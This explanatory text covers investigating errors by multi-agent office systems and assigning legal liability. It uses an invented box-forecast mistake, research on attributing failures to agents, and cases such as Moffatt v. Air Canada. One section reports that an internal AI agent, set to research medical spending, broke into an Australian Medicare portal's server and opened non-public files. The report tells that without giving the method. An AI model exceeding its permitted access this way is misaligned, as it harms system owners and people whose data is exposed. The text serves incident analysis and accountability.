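Once the buyer has read the reply, the suspension rule works. Four approved emails are still in the outbox, two of them about delivery charges, and the buyer can hold all four without asking anyone. The buyer can also phone the box maker and withdraw the demand. But the box maker will want to know whether it will receive its €120, and the table does not list who may promise that. The head of purchasing could let the buyer confirm payments of up to €500 if a contract or written agreement supports them.

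Next, the clerk corrects the invoice table and looks for similar errors. He only has permission to read the order, so the buyer has to add the missing delivery charge to it.

According to the run record, an agent did not follow the rule to mark unmentioned charges "open". The head of purchasing answers for relying on a written instruction that no software enforced. She can ask the IT team to block emails about unmentioned charges until purchasing has replied, and the team then answers for whether the block works. The vendor would share responsibility if its software had, for instance, sent a different text from the one the buyer approved. An internal table cannot settle the legal question of whether anyone could claim money from the vendor.

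The buyer's responsibility depends on the conditions at the time of approval. If the contract was attached and the buyer had time to read it, the buyer should explain the mistake and recheck the other approved emails. If the buyer had ten minutes to approve all 30 emails, the head of purchasing is also responsible for the mistake, because she set the deadline.

The company should repeat the exercise with the buyer on holiday, when the box maker's reply would reach the buyer's inbox but go unread.

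## Investigating a failure and settling liability

An internal table of duties sets out what people in the company should do after a mistake. A supplier that has lost money will want the company to pay, whoever made the mistake.

In an invented example, the company now lets its agents tell suppliers how much it expects to buy next month. The email agent tells the box maker that the company will need about 12,000 boxes, although the right number is 1,200. The buyer, who is mainly looking at disputed amounts, approves the email. The box maker buys €16,000 worth of extra cardboard, learns of the mistake two weeks later and resells the cardboard for €13,500, losing €2,500.

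### Five steps of an investigation

1. Preserve the record. Someone who took no part in the run copies the same material as after an emergency stop and notes the versions of the model and harness, because the vendor may soon update them.
2. List the effects outside the organisation. The clerk uses the mail system's log, since the agents' own report may be incomplete, and finds that three other suppliers also received forecasts ten times too high.
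3. Find where the error entered. The clerk traces the 12,000 back to a forecast table, where an agent had multiplied 1,200 by ten. Four hours before the email, another agent had read a delivery note for packing tape and told the group that order quantities were in packs of ten. This was true only of the tape.
4. Decide which control should have caught it. A program that compared each forecast with the previous month's order would have flagged all four emails.
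5. Correct and notify. The company withdraws the forecasts, deletes the note about packs of ten and tells each supplier what went wrong.

The company should start notifying people before the investigation ends. Once it has the list from step 2, it can phone the four suppliers, who may otherwise keep buying materials while the clerk reads the record.

Step 4 needs a more specific answer than "the reviewer missed it". Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their failed runs. The underlying errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 invented facts, six garbled handovers, four misread observations and two defective assignments. A reviewer who checks sources will catch an invented fact but may approve an accurate answer to the wrong question. The company also has to find out whether the control was missing, failed to run or raised an alarm that someone ignored, because adding another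 check would not help with an ignored alarm.

Restarting the agents from a saved point often doesn't correct the failure either. Wang and colleagues judged that restarting from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the assignment or a rule for stopping, so the restarted agents would have run into it again.

### Naming the agent and the step

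Reading run records takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

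Their definition of a decisive mistake uses a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the wrong action of agent i at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust what follows. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake was decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts. Lawyers use a similar test for causation when they ask whether a loss would have occurred but for a particular act.

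Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model find the decisive mistake. The model read the whole record at once, judged it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. At best, the methods identified the agent that made the mistake in 53.5% of cases and the step where it happened in 14.2%. For Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, no method found the right step in more than 8.77% of cases. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

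Newer models have done better, but on different data. The best model that Rahman and colleagues tested in 2026 found the exact first mistake in about a quarter to a third of software and command-line runs. Some of the Who&When labels also attribute the failure to the wrong agent in runs that a content filter had cut short, so a method could be marked correct for a wrong explanation. The invented company can use a model to decide where to start reading, but it should not tell a supplier what went wrong based only on the model's answer.

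The step that looks decisive may also come well after the error began. In the box maker's case, the wrong email would not have gone out if the email agent had compared 12,000 with last month's invoice, if the forecasting agent had left out the multiplication, or if the agent that read the delivery note had limited its message to tape. Someone reading the record will probably notice the email first, and if the investigation ends there, three other suppliers will keep their wrong forecasts.

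In some Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step than the one people had marked as decisive, with a median gap of three steps. In 11 of the 88 runs they placed the origin later, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of a different one. Of all 95 failed runs, 34 also had a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, which an investigator could easily miss by stopping at the first plausible cause.

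Some causes of a failure do not appear in the run record. If someone in IT had removed the units column from the order export, the agents would have had to guess the unit, and the record would not show why. The clerk could learn this only by asking colleagues what had changed since the last correct run.

### Telling those affected: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare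 portal's server without an account or password.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI's security team identifies the breach in a review of past runs | 54 or 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff first look at the email | 85 |
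| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 93 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 98 |

The 84-day figure comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, which dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Counting from the Australian date of the breach gives 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* confirms the main dates.

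OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to discover the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that time. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have affected only the remaining 30 days. Another nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had sent the notice to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Staff there found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said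 OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates.

The case also shows why updates are necessary. OpenAI's public statement, in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The email of 10 September added that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially described the agent's contact with three other websites as apparently normal, but one belonged to an institute from which the agent had tried to get non-public data, according to the tabled documents.

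The government called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. But until the agency knew about the weakness, it could not stop other attackers from exploiting it.

For a wrong forecast, a useful first notice would be: "On Monday we told you we expected to need 12,000 boxes next month. The right number is 1,200. Please do not buy materials for the larger quantity. We are still finding out how the mistake happened and will phone you again by Thursday." The buyer should also phone the box maker and make sure someone has understood the message.

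Rules on when to report such incidents are still developing. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports. In November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

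### Why the agent itself cannot be liable

Only a legal person can be liable for damages. A legal person can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Legislators have extended this status to companies but not to AI agents, so an agent cannot own money or be sued.

The word "agent" causes some confusion because in law it means a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind the principal to a contract. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. The law of agency therefore applies to the buyer who approved the email, not to the software, even though the software wrote it.

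The best-known decision on the question is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

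The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

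The decision also matters for anyone who keeps run records. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit the relevant part, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal therefore inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If the invented company deleted the run record after the box maker complained, a court might similarly infer that the record would not have helped the company.

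The supplier can reach the company by three main legal routes, although the details differ between countries:

- Contract. If an email amounts to an order or a promise, the company may have to keep it even if no person wrote it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, software can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did.
- Agency. The buyer is an employee who approves emails to suppliers. If the box maker could reasonably believe that the buyer had authority, an internal rule against such approvals usually does not release the company.
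- Negligence. The company may be liable if it did not take reasonable care in setting up the agents or checking their statements, and someone suffered a loss by relying on them.

### What newer laws add

| Law | Date | What it provides | Effect on the box maker's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Helps if Californian law applies |
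| EU AI Act, duties on deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | Probably none, because ordering boxes is not a high-risk use |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Software counts as a product, and its manufacturer can be liable for a defect without negligence | None, because the claimant is a company with a purely financial loss |

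AB 316 prevents both developers and users of an AI agent from blaming its autonomy for harm, but the claimant still has to prove the case. The defendant can still argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

A deployer's duties under the AI Act depend on the system's purpose. The same company could fall under the high-risk rules if it used agents to evaluate its clerks' performance or to rate the creditworthiness of a self-employed supplier. Even then, a supplier would have to base a claim for damages on other law, because the Act provides for supervision and fines. Six months of logs may also be too little for a dispute. In Germany, for example, the usual limitation period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it.

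The Product Liability Directive lets natural persons claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If a defect in the vendor's software destroyed an employee's private photographs, the employee could claim from the manufacturer. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control can itself count as the manufacturer.

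### What the box maker would have to prove

Suppose the company has also withheld the €120 delivery charge that it had agreed to pay. The box maker would have several possible claims:

| Claim | Against whom | What the box maker has to prove | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid delivery charge | The company, under the contract | The agreement, the delivery and the missing payment | €120 plus interest |
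| Wrong forecast | The company, for negligence | A duty of care, a false statement, lack of care, reasonable reliance and a loss | Up to €2,500 |
| Cancelled order, if the email was an order | The company, under the contract | That the parties had agreed on 12,000 boxes | €7,900, if it would have earned €5,400 on the extra boxes |
| Faulty software | The vendor, for negligence | That the vendor owed a duty to a stranger and that its software caused the loss | Probably nothing |

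The delivery charge is the easiest claim, because the box maker doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Contract law also leads to the largest sum. If the email was a binding order, the company has to put the box maker in the position it would have been in had the company bought the boxes, including the lost profit. For a negligent statement, the company has to put the box maker in the position it would have been in without the statement. An email that the company "will need about 12,000 boxes" reads more like a forecast than an order, so it may not bind the company unless the supply contract makes forecasts binding.

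The negligence claim has the same five elements that the tribunal applied in Moffatt. The email proves the false statement, and purchase and resale invoices prove the loss. The business relationship between the company and its supplier supports a duty of care. German negligence law mostly excludes purely financial losses, so in Germany the box maker would instead rely on the duties that such a relationship creates.

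The harder questions are whether the company took reasonable care and whether the box maker should have believed the number. As evidence of care, the company could show its written assignment, its automatic checks and the results of tests with planted errors. Its case would be weak if it had no check on quantities or had given the buyer ten minutes to approve 30 emails. The run record may weaken its case further, because last month's order for 1,200 boxes was available to the agents throughout the run.

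The company would reply that the box maker usually delivers 1,200 boxes and should have asked about an order ten times as large. Moffatt had no comparable reason to doubt the chatbot. If a court found the box maker one quarter responsible for its own loss, the claim would fall from €2,500 to €1,875.

After paying, the company could try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. Many software contracts limit the vendor's liability and don't guarantee that a model's output is correct. Here, an agent misapplied a delivery note and the company's own checks missed it, so the company would probably bear the cost.

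### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers see little need for new principles. Business Law Today calls Moffatt a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If a company is responsible when a fixed program displays a wrong price, it would be odd to excuse the company because it chose a less predictable program.

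But Moffatt only weakly supports a general rule about agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much testing is reasonable for a system whose answers nobody can fully predict. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an office agent may place an order or change a record.

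By contrast, Collard (2026), who works for the security company KnowBe4, describes an "accountability gap" in *AI acts like an employee*, partly because it is hard to prove intent when an agent makes a mistake. This argument is weak for most disputes between businesses, since claims over an unpaid invoice or a negligent statement do not require proof of intent. Collard also says that insurance may not cover a loss from an agent's error in the way it covers an ordinary hack, which is more relevant to the invented company. The company should ask its insurer about this before it lets agents send forecasts.

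Intent matters much more in criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach broke no current law. However, the Australian Federal Police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is now considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct. Prosecutors could then focus on a company's precautions instead of having to prove that someone intended the breach.

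The box maker's biggest problem may be getting evidence. It has the email but not the run record, and how much the company must disclose depends on the country. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation, but withdrew it in 2025. Even with full access, the box maker might have to pay an expert to read a record of up to 1,500 tool calls, which could cost more than the €2,500 it lost.
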